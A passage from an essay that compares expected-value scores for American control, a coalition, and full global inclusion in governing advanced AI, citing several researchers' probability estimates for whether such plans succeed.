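Suppose the fallback is American control, which scores 0.29, and a campaign for a coalition has a 30% chance of success. That campaign is worth 0.34. If including everyone were as safe as the coalition, it would score 0.55, and a campaign for it would need about a 16% chance of success to be worth as much.

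It is hard to say whether full inclusion could meet that standard. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Plan A, which needs far fewer governments to agree, has a 5–20% chance of happening in some form. Friedman reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%, and argues that Washington would be least willing to offer the access to American research that would attract China. Kokotajlo thinks nobody really knows what will be feasible. He thinks people in Washington are good at judging what is possible now, but not what will be possible after a few more years of changes from AI.

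The 16% also depends on the assumption that a failed campaign for control by all of humanity leaves the United States in sole control. Forethought has a similar concern, because demanding a global democracy could put the United States off any shared project. But negotiators who fail to get 193 governments to agree might still settle for a coalition of nine. If seeking control by all of humanity didn't make the coalition less likely, it would be worth trying even with a very small chance of success.
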